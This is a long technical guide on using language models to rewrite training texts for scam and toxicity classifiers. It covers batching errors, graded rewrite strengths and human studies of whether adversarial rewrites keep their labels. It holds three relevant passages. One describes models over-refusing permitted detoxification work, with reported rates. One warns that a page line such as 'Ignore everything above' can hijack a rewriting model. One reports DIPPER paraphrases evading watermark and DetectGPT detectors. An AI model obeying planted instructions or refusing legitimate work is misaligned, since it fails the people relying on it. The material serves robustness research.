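| Original | Its class | Rewrite attached to it | Class of that rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Mixed | Its own | Correct |
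| 4 | Harmless | 4 and 5 merged | Partly scam |
| 5 | Scam | 6 | Harmless |
| 6 | Harmless | 7 | Scam |
| 7 | Scam | 8 | Harmless |
| 8 | Harmless | 9 | Scam |
| 9 | Scam | 10 | Harmless |
| 10 | Harmless | None | None |

Five rewrites are now attached to the wrong originals, and all five inherit the wrong label. A harmless page also has a scam spliced into it, and text 10 has no rewrite. If the batch had mixed the two classes evenly and at random, about half of the five would have the wrong label. The program raises no error unless someone has written it to count the rewrites.

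The damage depends on how the model labels the merged item. If it keeps the original numbers and skips from 4 to 6, only text 5 is missing. If it writes "Texts 4 and 5:", the pattern does not match the label, and the merged text becomes the end of rewrite 3.

If rewrites in PP3D's synonym batches were matched to the wrong originals, training examples would pair one page's screenshot with another page's text. A picture of a fake lottery might come with a warning about a virus. The labels would still be correct, because King and colleagues augmented only scam pages. But the mismatched pairs would appear only among the scams, so the detector could learn to treat a mismatch as evidence of a scam. That would not help it on real pages, where the text comes from the screenshot itself.

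Errors like this can also go unnoticed because the trained classifier still performs well. Radliński and colleagues tested back-translation, in which a model translates a text into another language and back again. The GPT-4 results had an average embedding similarity of 0.85 to the originals, but the GPT-4-turbo results averaged only 0.15. The GPT-4-turbo texts also shared almost no words with the originals and were on average more than twice as long. Radliński and colleagues interpret this as high diversity. Matching texts to the wrong originals would explain the low similarity, and added commentary would explain the length, but the published averages are not enough to confirm either explanation. A DistilBERT classifier trained on the GPT-4-turbo texts reached the same F1 score on the augmented classes, 0.313, as one trained on the GPT-4 texts.

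### Other ways for a batch to go wrong

The source text may contain something that looks like a label. If page 7 shows a sample phone message headed "Text 3:", a faithful rewrite will keep the heading. The pattern then cuts rewrite 7 short at that heading and treats the rest as a second rewrite of text 3, which may overwrite the real one.

A page can also contain instructions, such as "Translate this page" or "Ignore everything above". A rewriting model might follow them instead of rewording them, and in a batch this can affect the other nine texts as well. Putting the texts in separate data fields and telling the model to treat them only as material to rewrite should help, but the model may still follow the instructions.

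If a long reply stops partway through text 9, counting the items will show that text 10 is missing but not that text 9 is incomplete. The model may also add remarks before or after the rewrites. The program discards an opening remark because it comes before the first label, but a closing remark such as "Let me know if you need more variations" becomes part of the tenth rewrite. If the model adds a closing remark to every reply, a tenth of the rewrites will end with one.

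Texts in the same batch can also influence each other. One page's phone number or brand name may turn up in the next page's rewrite, or the model may use the same synonym in every rewrite in the batch. Pipal and colleagues found that several models sorted tweets by topic more accurately in larger batches, possibly because the other tweets helped them tell the categories apart. In rewriting, though, such influence mostly reduces variety.

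### Refusals

Models sometimes refuse to rewrite harmful text, as GPT-3.5 did with some of Josten and Weis's spam. They may refuse even when asked to make the text less harmful. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of requests to remove the toxicity from hateful or abusive comments, depending on the model and the data set. The highest rates were on HateXplain, probably because it contains the most words for identity groups.

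Refusals therefore change the make-up of the data. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 toxic comments mention an ethnic or religious group, and that the model refuses to rewrite 30% of those and 5% of the others. That leaves 140 rewrites that mention a group and 760 that do not, so the share that do falls from 20% to 15.6%. The classifier gets proportionally fewer new examples of abuse that mentions these groups, which may be the most important kind to detect.

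Batching can increase the number of texts lost to refusals. If a model would refuse 3% of texts sent individually, and one such text makes it refuse the whole batch, it will refuse about 26% of batches of ten (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Size alone can also trigger refusals. Pipal and colleagues had to add an instruction for GPT-5-nano because it sometimes refused to label large batches of tweets, treating the request as outside its intended use.

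Softened rewrites are harder to spot than refusals. In *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025), models asked to clean up or explain toxic material often censored or paraphrased the explicit words that a classifier needs. The researchers instead asked for an explanation and an unaltered list of the offensive expressions.

Searching for "sorry" or "I cannot" is a poor way to find refusals, because a scam message may contain a line such as "Sorry, we cannot process your payment". *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a judge model that worked better than keywords or regular expressions. The model was prompted to check whether the reply could itself be a social media post. If it could, it did not count as a refusal, however much it moralised. For *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a data set of toxic texts and milder versions, the researchers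 trained a separate classifier to remove refusals.

A second prompt can recover some refused texts. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) sent its refused texts again with more detailed instructions, though the model still refused some. The paper used GPT-4o mini because it refused less often than GPT-4o in early tests.

For the remaining texts, older methods are a reasonable substitute. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that rewriting with GPT-4o or Llama 3.2 did not consistently beat back-translation or a small paraphrasing model for augmenting toxicity classifiers' training data. Plain copies can also help keep a class from shrinking. When Radliński and colleagues duplicated examples of rare emotions, DistilBERT's F1 score on those emotions rose from 0.174 to 0.307, the same as with their best GPT-4 paraphrases.

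### Does a strict format make the rewrites worse?

JSON is a text format that stores values under named fields, so a reply can give each rewrite an identifier and a text field. A schema lists the fields that the reply must contain. The developer can describe the schema in the prompt, and the software running the model can also enforce it through constrained decoding. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the format and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one.

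Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this cannot make a correct answer less likely under certain conditions. Let P(Y) be the probability of the correct answer Y without the constraint, and let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t along the way to Y. With the constraint, the probability becomes

P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

No Z is greater than 1, so the result is at least P(Y). If the model puts 10% of its probability on forbidden tokens at one step and none at the others, an answer's probability rises from 0.63 to 0.70. The proof assumes that the correct answer fits the format and that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. It does not cover cases where the format also restricts the reasoning.

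Experiments give conflicting results on whether asking for a format or enforcing it lowers scores more. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic. They found that asking for a format in the prompt lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format lowered them by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for three open-weight models on school mathematics. Asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly or even raised them, while enforcing it lowered them by between 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

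Replacing synonyms takes much less reasoning than these tasks, so the losses may not carry over. Lee and colleagues also tested writing, but asked for LaTeX, a markup language for documents, instead of JSON. This lowered the quality of Qwen3-32B's writing by 6.8 points from a baseline of 56.7, but by only 0.5 when the model wrote freely and then reformatted its text in a second step. Three recent closed models lost almost nothing on the reasoning tasks when the prompt merely asked for a format.

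A schema is therefore probably safe with a recent commercial model and riskier with a small open-weight one. The developer can test this by rewriting the same hundred texts with and without the schema. If the schema makes the rewrites worse, the simplest alternative is to send one text per request and ask for only the rewrite. The program has a record of which original it sent, so the reply needs no label.

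The program needs its own checks because a reply in a valid format can still have incorrect contents. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models returned valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid replies for two of three models but lowered it for the third, GPT-5.4, from 86.9% to 80.8%.

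### A procedure that catches most of these errors

The following procedure is for synonym replacement, where a good rewrite has nearly the same length as the original.

```
for each batch of up to ten texts:
    give every text a random identifier, such as "k7f2"
    send the instructions, then the texts as JSON fields: id, text
    ask for the same fields back, with a schema if available
    save the raw reply

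    if the reply is not valid JSON:
        put the whole batch on the retry list
        go to the next batch

    if the reply contains an unknown identifier:
        record the error

    for every text that was sent:
        find the returned items with its identifier
        put the text on the retry list if:
            there is not exactly one such item
            the item is a refusal
            the item is identical to the original
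            its length is below 0.7 or above 1.4 times the original's
            its digits differ from the original's
            it is more similar to another original in the batch
        otherwise save the original, the rewrite and the label together

for every text on the retry list:
    send it alone, at most twice, and repeat the checks
    if it still fails, record its class and the reason
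```

Random identifiers prevent the slip in the table. A model that merges two texts can continue with the next number, but it is unlikely to produce the next random code. The merged rewrite comes back under one identifier, and the other identifier is missing. The length check will usually catch the merged rewrite, and the program still matches texts 6 to 10 to their own rewrites. A false label inside a page is also harmless, because the program no longer searches the text for labels. A reply that stops early lacks its closing brackets, so it is not valid JSON.

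The last check uses embedding similarity to compare each rewrite with all the originals in its batch. It works poorly when the originals resemble each other, as pages from one scam campaign often do. Shuffling the texts before batching makes swapped rewrites easier to detect. The length limits are starting points. Very short texts need looser limits because replacing one word in a button label can double its length.

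Karpo and Chernodub's program similarly numbers the sentences, requests a result for every number and checks the reply against a strict schema. If a provider rejects the schema, the program asks for ordinary JSON instead. Their findings on batch size suggest that the model may rewrite texts retried one at a time more heavily than the rest. Recording which texts were retried lets the developer compare the two groups.

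### What to record

To repeat the job, another developer needs the exact prompt, batch size, text order, model version and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. King and colleagues' appendix on synonym replacement gives the prompt, batch size and rate limit, but no temperature or dated model version. Karpo and Chernodub's program copies its settings file into the results folder. They gave dated versions for OpenAI's models, such as gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14, but only general names for Anthropic's and Google's models because those companies did not provide dated identifiers. They also warn that providers can update a model without notice.

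A developer who uses a hosted model should keep the raw replies as well as the settings, because the same prompt may not produce the same texts again. Counting refusals and failed texts by class shows whether the rewritten set still has the same mix of classes as the original.

The record should also include the provider's terms of use as of the day of the run. Before starting, the developer should check whether the terms allow customers to train a classifier on the model's output and whether they restrict requests for harmful text. If every rewrite is labelled with the model that produced it, the developer can later remove one provider's texts and retrain without them.

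## How can rewrites be made in graded strengths?

Graded schemes alter the same text at several set strengths, so testers can plot a classifier's accuracy against rewrite strength. The curve shows how heavily a text can be altered before the classifier fails, whereas a single score depends on the strength the tester chose.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, plotted such curves with RobTest, a toolkit that alters texts by set amounts. They tested RoBERTa-base, a pre-trained language model, on film reviews, and it classified 95.3% of the original reviews correctly. Its accuracy averaged 90.1% with typos in 5% of the characters, 65.5% with typos in 30%, and 54.4% with typos in 60%, which is little better than guessing between two classes. Tested at only one strength, the classifier could have seemed robust or useless, depending on the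 strength chosen.

The curve also depends on the number of rewrites per text. Chen and colleagues made at least 100 altered versions of each review at each strength, and the figures above are averages over those versions. When they counted a review as correct only if the classifier got every version right, accuracy at the 5% strength was 35.5%. A tester should therefore make the same number of rewrites at every strength, or the strengths with more rewrites will look harder than they are.

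Graded schemes also let researchers mix easy and hard training examples in known proportions. For example, King and colleagues retrained PP3D on 10,000 unaltered examples and 2,000 examples from each of their five levels.

### PP3D's five levels

King and colleagues told gpt-4.1-mini that it was an adversarial text generator whose rewrites should fool classifiers or text-recognition programs. The model had no access to the detector's answers, so the levels control how much the text changes rather than how difficult it is for the detector. The example sentences in this table are invented.

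| Level | Change requested | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Your computer is infected with a virus. Call our support team now to remove it. |
| 1 | Character noise, such as typos and misread letters | Your cornputer is infected with a vlrus. Call our supp0rt team now to remove it. |
| 2 | Character noise plus light paraphrase, with the meaning kept | Your cornputer has a vlrus. Phone our help team right away to delete it. |
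| 3 | Paraphrase, antonyms, misleading insertions or reordering, with the meaning partly changed | Your computer was infected with a virus. Our support team may call you later about updates. |
| 4 | Inversion of the meaning, in text that is still somewhat readable | Your computer is free of viruses. Never call our support team, because there is nothing to remove. |
| 5 | Severe distortion of both characters and meaning | Yuor vlrus saef c0mp nt. Tema cal1 remvoe nevr supp0rt it n0. |

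King and colleagues then compared 1,000 texts with their rewrites at every level. The averages were:

| Level | Edit distance | Embedding similarity | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 0.931 | 0.940 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.934 | 0.753 |
| 3 | 195 | 0.884 | 0.684 |
| 4 | 212 | 0.815 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 274 | 0.264 | 0.124 |

ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the subsequence has k words and the texts have m and n words, the score is

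ROUGE-L = 2k / (m + n).

For instance, "Call our support team now to remove it" has eight words, and "Phone our help team right away to delete it" has nine. The longest common subsequence is "our … team … to … it", which has four words, so the score is (2 × 4) / (8 + 9), or 0.47. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

King and colleagues concluded that strength rises consistently from level to level. Edit distance and ROUGE-L support this, but embedding similarity to the original is slightly higher at level 2 (a light paraphrase) than at level 1 (a few typos). A likely reason is that the encoder breaks misspelled words into unfamiliar fragments, while a light paraphrase consists of ordinary words.

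The steps are also uneven. The average edit distance rises by 116 from level 1 to level 2, but by only 17 from level 3 to level 4, where the meaning is supposed to go from partly changed to inverted. Adding "not" is often enough to invert a sentence, so an inversion takes few edits. ROUGE-L cannot detect an inversion either. Changing "Your computer is infected" to "Your computer is compromised" or to "Your computer is protected" gives the same score, 0.75. Embedding similarity has a related weakness, and still averages 0.815 at level 4. These averages show that the texts changed more at higher levels, but not that they changed in the ways the prompt described.

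Dividing each edit distance by the length of the text would show what proportion of it changed, since 34 edits alter a short warning far more than a full page. Reporting the spread as well as the average would show how much the levels overlap. With averages as close as 195 and 212, many level 3 rewrites may have changed the text more than many level 4 rewrites did.

### Are the rewrites plausible to a reader?

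King and colleagues intended the rewrites to become harder for the detector "while remaining plausible to a human reader". Levels 1 and 2 fit this aim, but the level 3 prompt allows misleading insertions, and the level 4 prompt requires inverting the meaning. The level 5 prompt describes the result as "hard to read or nonsensical", which contradicts the aim. King and colleagues did not report asking people to read the rewrites at any level.

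They include the higher levels because attackers may target the text-recognition program. They cite earlier research in which altered images made such programs misread words, jumble them or replace them with their opposites. A visitor might see "Your computer is infected" on the screen while Tesseract passes "Your computer is protected" to the detector. The page is still a scam, so the label stays correct even though the meaning of the recognised text has changed. The visitor never sees that text, so only the altered image has to look plausible.

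This argument justifies keeping the scam label at levels 3 to 5, but it doesn't show that attackers could produce such text. King and colleagues edited the text directly instead of attacking Tesseract, and paired it with screenshots they had altered separately to mislead the image half of the detector. Making Tesseract misread one word is probably much easier than making it read a whole page as a fluent message with the opposite meaning, as at level 4. Running Tesseract on altered screenshots would show which levels are realistic.

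The argument also doesn't apply to a filter for emails or comments, where the reader and the classifier receive the same text. An email that tells people their computer has no viruses and not to call is no longer a technical-support scam, so letting it through is not an error. A developer who borrows the PP3D prompt for such a filter should use only levels 1 and 2.

### Limiting what the model may edit

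Developers can also set the strength by telling the model which parts of a text it may change. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, did this to make lightly and heavily edited texts for training a detector of AI involvement. For light edits, the model had to rewrite the text sentence by sentence, keeping each sentence about the same length and not merging or splitting any. For heavy edits, it could restructure both sentences and paragraphs. Both prompts required the model to preserve all the facts, so the two levels differ in form but should have the same content.

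The strength of the rewrites was checked with a normalised edit distance, which allows for text length. For news articles rewritten by GPT-4o, a threshold of 0.233 put 95.0% of the light edits on one side and 97.7% of the heavy edits on the other. This is a better check than comparing averages because it shows how many individual rewrites have the intended strength.

The right threshold depends on the model and the text. With Claude Sonnet 4, it was 0.298 for the news articles and 0.678 for five-sentence stories. With GPT-4o, it was 0.605 for the stories. A distance of 0.5 would therefore count as a heavy edit of a news article but a light edit of a story. Some of the difference comes from length, since Claude's heavy edits of the stories were on average 2.7 times as long as the originals. These longer versions probably added details, despite the instruction about facts. A developer should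 set the thresholds on a sample of the actual data and limit the length of the rewrites.

### Numerical controls

A paraphrasing model can also take the strength of the rewrite as a number. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduces DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that takes two such numbers. Lexical diversity (L) sets how many words change, and order diversity (O) sets how much their order changes. Both run from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, and L = 20 means that roughly 20% of the words change.

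Krishna and colleagues trained DIPPER to follow these numbers using pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels. For each pair of matching passages, they shuffled the sentences of one and measured how it differed from the other. They calculated L from the overlap in words and O from Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of shared words and runs from 1, if all pairs keep their order, to −1, if all are reversed. They attached both values to the shuffled passage and trained the model to produce the other passage from it. A user can then set the values to request a particular amount of change.

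They used DIPPER to attack detectors of machine-written text. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for text by GPT-2 XL, an older language model. One detector checks for a watermark, which is a statistical pattern planted in the choice of words. The other, DetectGPT, tests whether small changes make the text less probable to a language model. The last column gives the share of paraphrases whose automatic score for similarity to the original was at least about as high as human paraphrases usually get.

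| DIPPER setting | Watermark detector | DetectGPT | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrase | 100.0% | 70.3% | – |
| L = 20 | 97.1% | 28.7% | 99.2% |
| L = 40 | 85.8% | 15.4% | 98.4% |
| L = 60 | 68.9% | 8.7% | 96.9% |
| L = 60, O = 60 | 57.2% | 4.6% | 94.3% |

DetectGPT lost more than half of its detections at the lightest setting, while most of the drop in the watermark detector's rate came at the stronger settings. A test at L = 60 alone would have missed this difference. The last two rows isolate the effect of reordering, because L stays at 60 and only O changes. Reordering lowered the watermark detector's rate by a further 11.7 points.

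Detectors of machine-written text are easier to test with paraphrases, because a machine's paraphrase of such text is still machine-written even if its meaning drifts. With a scam filter, the tester has to check that the paraphrased message is still a scam.

In early experiments, Krishna and colleagues found that DIPPER controlled the amount of change much better than GPT-3.5 did, with paraphrases of similar quality. Newer models may follow a request such as "change 20% of the words" more closely, but a developer should still measure how much the text changed.

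An adjustable control also makes it easier to compare two rewriting methods fairly. *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation* (2020) describes a setting that pushes a paraphrase away from the original wording, and suggests adjusting it until the paraphrases are as diverse as those from an earlier method. Without this matching, one method may fool a classifier more often only because it changes more of the text.

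### Paraphrasing the paraphrase

When a model repeatedly rewrites its own output, the number of passes is a poor measure of the rewrite's strength. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight language models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. The paraphrases tended to alternate between two forms. In one example, "serves as a safeguard to prevent" appeared in round 7, became "acts as a protection to stop" in round 8, and returned in round 9. For GPT-4o-mini, the normalised edit distance between paraphrases two rounds apart averaged only 0.17. The pattern persisted when the researchers varied the prompt or switched between models.

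DIPPER may behave differently, because its settings require a certain amount of change at every pass. Krishna and colleagues warn that repeated passes would make the meaning drift too far, although they did not test this. Zhao and colleagues used one and two passes of DIPPER, at L = 60 and O = 60, as their two levels of attack. The second pass hardly lowered embedding similarity and reduced their detector's accuracy only a little further. Their published accuracies imply that a detector trained without such paraphrases correctly classified about 49% of GPT-4o's news texts after one pass and 42% after two, compared with 98% on a test set without paraphrases.

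A developer who wants rewrites at three strengths should therefore make each one from the original text with a different instruction. This also prevents an error in the first rewrite from carrying over into the others.

### Measuring the strength afterwards

The strength of a rewrite can also be measured from the finished text, as RobTest does. For deliberate typos and look-alike characters, RobTest divides the number of edited characters by the length of the text. For changes to words, it uses the share of words that changed, and for changes to whole sentences, it uses 1 minus the embedding similarity. These measures work for any rewrite, whatever prompt or program produced it.

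However, rewrites of the same degree can do different amounts of damage. Chen and colleagues had three people judge whether altered film reviews kept both their label and the meaning that justified it. The table shows the share that passed, out of 50 reviews for each type and degree.

| Alteration | Degree 0.1 | Degree 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 94% | 26% |
| Look-alike characters | 98% | 94% |
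| Synonyms | 32% | 20% |
| Inflection, such as "watch" to "watched" | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence structure | 28% | 6% |

At a degree of 0.3, every inflected review was still valid, but only one in five reviews with synonyms was. A well-prompted language model should do better than 20%, because these synonyms came from dictionaries and the judges saw only rewrites that had fooled the classifier. Validity still differs between the rows, so a tester should not conclude that a classifier is weaker on synonyms than on inflection just because it made more errors at the same degree.

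The degree of a rewrite was still a useful guide to its validity, because it matched the judges' ratings better than sentence similarity, grammar errors or perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model).

Chen and colleagues also combine the results for each type of alteration into one score. They start with the accuracy at the strongest degree, θ₁, and work towards the weakest:

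V₁ = θ₁, and Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ.

The paper sets β to 0.5, so the weakest degree gets half the weight and the next weakest gets a quarter. This suits a measure of robustness, because weak alterations are more likely to be valid. In this formula, a larger β puts more weight on heavily altered texts, although the paper recommends a smaller β for that purpose.

A measure of a rewrite's strength should count every change to the text. *MPAT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines strength as the percentage of words that a program replaces with synonyms, but this leaves out any paraphrasing the program may already have done to part of the sentence. Two texts with the same percentage can therefore differ from their originals by very different amounts.

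### Why a single scale hides the cause of a failure

Suppose a scam filter catches 95% of rewrites at PP3D's level 1 and 70% at level 2. Level 2 adds paraphrases, but it also keeps the character noise and may increase it, since the prompt describes this level as "noisier". The lower catch rate may be due to the new words, the additional typos, or both together. Level 3 adds reordering, insertions and antonyms as possible causes.

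The developer needs to know the cause because each problem has a different remedy. A spelling corrector could fix a weakness to typos but would not help with unfamiliar wording, which calls for more varied training examples. If an email filter's failures come from rewrites that inverted the meaning, the filter may not need fixing. In PP3D's test, the detection rate fell to 4.0% at level 5, but image noise increased along with the text level, so the test cannot show how much of the fall came from the text.

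Separate controls avoid this problem. The model in *Quality Controlled Paraphrase Generation* (2022) takes a sentence and three numbers, which set how similar the meaning should be, how much the sentence structure should change and how much the wording should change. Each quality has its own measure. A program measures the change in structure by comparing the grammatical trees of the original and the rewrite with the words removed, and the change in wording by comparing the characters of their words, ignoring word order. *Neural Embeddings for Text* (2022) used this model to vary one quality while holding the other two fixed, which showed how strongly an embedding responded to each.

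Prompts can also separate the types of change. TF-Attack, which has ChatGPT sort words by importance, includes nine short instructions, each for one kind of edit. Li and colleagues wrote three each for characters, words and sentences, such as changing at most two letters, adding at most two neutral words, or changing the word order. They combined these edits within a sentence to make their attacks work on more classifiers, but a tester could use them one at a time. The limit of two would have to become a percentage, because two words are 10% of a 20-word message but only 1% of a 200-word page.

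### Separate scales with a fixed meaning

The following design grades rewrites on three scales, for spelling, wording and order. Before rewriting anything, the developer writes down what must stay the same. For the technical-support scam, every version must claim that the computer has a virus and urge the reader to call the team now to remove it. The original has 15 words.

| Scale | Measured strength | Rewrite |
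|---|---|---|
| Spelling 1 | 7% of words misspelled | Your computer is infcted with a virus. Call our support team now to remove it. |
| Spelling 2 | 20% | Your cmputer is infcted with a virus. Call our suport team now to remove it. |
| Spelling 3 | 40% | Your cmputer is infcted wth a virs. Call our suport team now to remve it. |
| Wording 1 | 7% of words replaced | Your computer is infected with a virus. Call our support team now to delete it. |
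| Wording 2 | 20% | Your machine is infected with a virus. Phone our support team now to delete it. |
| Wording 3 | 40% | Your machine is contaminated with a virus. Phone our help team immediately to delete it. |
| Order 1 | 4% of word pairs reversed | Your computer is infected with a virus. Now call our support team to remove it. |
| Order 2 | 14% | Your computer is infected with a virus. To remove it, call our support team now. |
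| Order 3 | 35% | To remove the virus your computer is infected with, call our support team now. |

The spelling scale doesn't need a language model, since a short program can misspell an exact share of the words. For the wording scale, the developer can ask the rewriting model for six replacements that suit the sentence. A program then puts them in random order and applies the first one, the first three or all six. Each level therefore has an exact number of replacements, and every stronger version contains all the changes in the weaker ones. If the model chose replacements separately for each level, a stronger version might leave an important word unchanged and be easier to classify.

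The order scale does need the model to write whole sentences. A suitable prompt would be:

> Rearrange the message below, using the same words wherever possible. You may move phrases and join sentences. Do not add or remove any claim, and do not change what the reader is told to do. Return only the rearranged message.

A program can then measure what fraction of the word pairs found in both texts have changed order, and use that to assign the rewrite to a level. Some rewrites will fall between levels, and the developer can discard them or ask for new ones. The strength 3 rewrite on the order scale also changes "a virus" to "the virus" and drops "it", so the scales are not perfectly separated. Recording all three measurements for every rewrite would show how much it also changed on the other two scales.

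Testing each scale on its own takes ten versions of every text, including the original, while testing every combination would take 64. A few mixed versions are still worth adding, such as one with strength 2 for both typos and new wording, because attackers can combine the two. These versions show whether the filter fails on the combination even when it handles each change separately.

Rewrites that invert a text's meaning belong in a separate test. A developer testing a detector like PP3D can keep the scam screenshot, change the recognised text to say that the computer is safe, and keep the scam label, because the visitor still sees the scam. If a filter receives only the text, a person should relabel each inverted message before anyone counts the filter's output as an error.

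## Does a rewrite still deserve its original label?

Whether a rewrite is valid depends on what the label describes. Suppose a language model wrote this fake product review:

> The battery in this phone is incredible. It lasts two full days, and I would happily buy the phone again.

A rewriting model returns:

> The battery in this phone is unbelievable. It hardly lasts two full days, and I would reluctantly buy the phone again.

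Three classifiers could each have a different task, and the rewrite is valid for only two of them:

| What the classifier identifies | Correct label, original | Correct label, rewrite | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Phones | Phones | Yes |
| Sentiment | Favourable | Unfavourable | No |
| Author | Machine | Machine | Yes |

If a person had written the original, a model's rewrite would also have changed the author label, so even a perfect paraphrase would have been invalid. The stories that Pfründer and colleagues used are labeled by whether the events happened. An invented story is still invented after rewording, but a true story becomes partly false if the model adds a made-up detail. PP3D's levels that change the meaning can keep the scam label only because the visitor still sees the original page.

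Researchers have asked people both whether rewrites keep the meaning and whether they keep the label. The two questions get very different answers.

### How readers judged the older attacks

Most human studies of validity tested word-swapping programs rather than prompted language models, so their percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The studies are still the best guide to how this kind of research can go wrong.

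Morris and colleagues showed people original reviews beside versions altered by TextFooler or by a genetic algorithm, which builds new versions from the most successful earlier ones. People rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed standard of 4 ("agree"). They advise against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

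In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) argued that almost all synonym-based attacks are invalid. They took 100 single-word swaps from each of four attacks and showed crowd workers the text around each swap, before and after, with the changed word highlighted. Workers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. The share of swaps scoring above 5 ("somewhat agree") was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for an attack that uses WordNet synonyms, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

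Most attacks swap several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap is. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, the estimated share of valid attacks is

p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

If each word substitution independently has a 24% chance of being valid, an attack that changes three words has a 1.4% chance of being valid. Hauser and colleagues concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve the meaning of the original text.

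The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. But some texts are easier to reword than others, so good swaps probably cluster in the same texts, which would make the estimate too low. A bigger problem for anyone testing a classifier is that the estimate covers whether a text keeps its meaning, not whether it keeps its label. A clumsy swap can spoil a sentence in a film review and still leave it clear that the reviewer disliked the film.

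In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested whether readers still gave altered texts their original label. They recruited 378 people and used nine attacks on reviews of up to 50 words. Each person labelled five altered and five unaltered texts as positive or negative, and never saw two versions of the same review in this part of the study. The answers matched the original label for 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The attacks therefore probably account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on altered texts.

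The attacks differed widely in how often readers gave their texts the original label. The rate was only 55.4% for BAE, which is close to guessing, but 87.5% for IGA, which uses an evolutionary search. A rewrite can also keep its label while losing much of its meaning. Readers gave texts from the Kuleshov attack the original label 86.8% of the time, yet scored them only 2.09 out of 4 for preserving the meaning.

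How often a rewrite keeps its label depends as much on the task as on the attack. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) collected 1.5 million successful attacks by twelve methods and had five crowd workers rate each of 5,581 altered texts on a five-point scale for sentiment or toxicity. A text kept its label if its median rating was on the correct side of 3. A median of exactly 3 counted as a lost label, so the lost labels include texts that left workers undecided as well as texts that changed sides. Overall, 67.6% of the texts kept their labels, but the share was 48% to 52% on the three sentiment data sets and about 81% on the three abuse data sets. A single adjective often decides the sentiment of a short text, as when one attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", while an abusive comment usually has more than one abusive feature.

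Topic labels also seem more likely than sentiment labels to stay correct after a rewrite. In *LBA*, GPT-4o checked whether altered texts kept their meaning. Three earlier word-swap attacks scored 61% to 66% on film reviews and 76% to 82% on news topics.

### Do people make better swaps?

These results might only show that programs choose words badly. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* by asking 43 crowd workers to replace single words in 170 long film reviews while keeping the meaning and grammar. The workers saw how the classifier's answer had moved after each round of changes, and they completed at least 15 rounds per review.

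The workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment of the rewrites, and only 58% of the workers' successful ones had kept the original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for four attack programs. Mozes and colleagues suggest that the rules of the task may be unrealistic even for people, and that attacks should change phrases instead of single words. The workers may also have changed the sentiment because that is the easiest way to change a sentiment classifier's output.

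The programs did better here than in most other studies, probably because the reviews were long. TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" in one review to "one of the neatest", but the rest of the review was so hostile that readers still gave it the most negative score. BAE kept the label in 82% of these reviews, compared with 55.4% of the short texts that Dyrmishi and colleagues used. Mozes and colleagues also left out 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3. Asthana and colleagues would have counted these as lost labels if their median rating was also 3.

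Four of these studies include TextFooler, and they give very different impressions of it:

| Study | What people judged | Texts | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | Meaning, one swap at a time | News items and short Yelp reviews | About 4% of attacks valid |
| Morris and colleagues | Meaning of the whole text | Film and Yelp reviews | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Sentiment | Reviews of up to 50 words | 85.9% kept the label |
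| Mozes and colleagues | Sentiment | Long film reviews | 93% kept the label |

A claim that "most attacks are invalid" therefore means little unless the reader knows what question the raters answered. A classifier's developer needs the rewrite to keep its original label, and by that standard TextFooler was much better than its reputation, while BAE was about as bad as its reputation.

### Rewrites by language models

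The first ratings of synonyms from a prompted language model were encouraging. Wang and colleagues hired two evaluators to label texts altered by LLM-Attack, TextFooler and BAE, all under LLM-Attack's strict checks:

| Texts | Judgments that matched the original label | Judged to be computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
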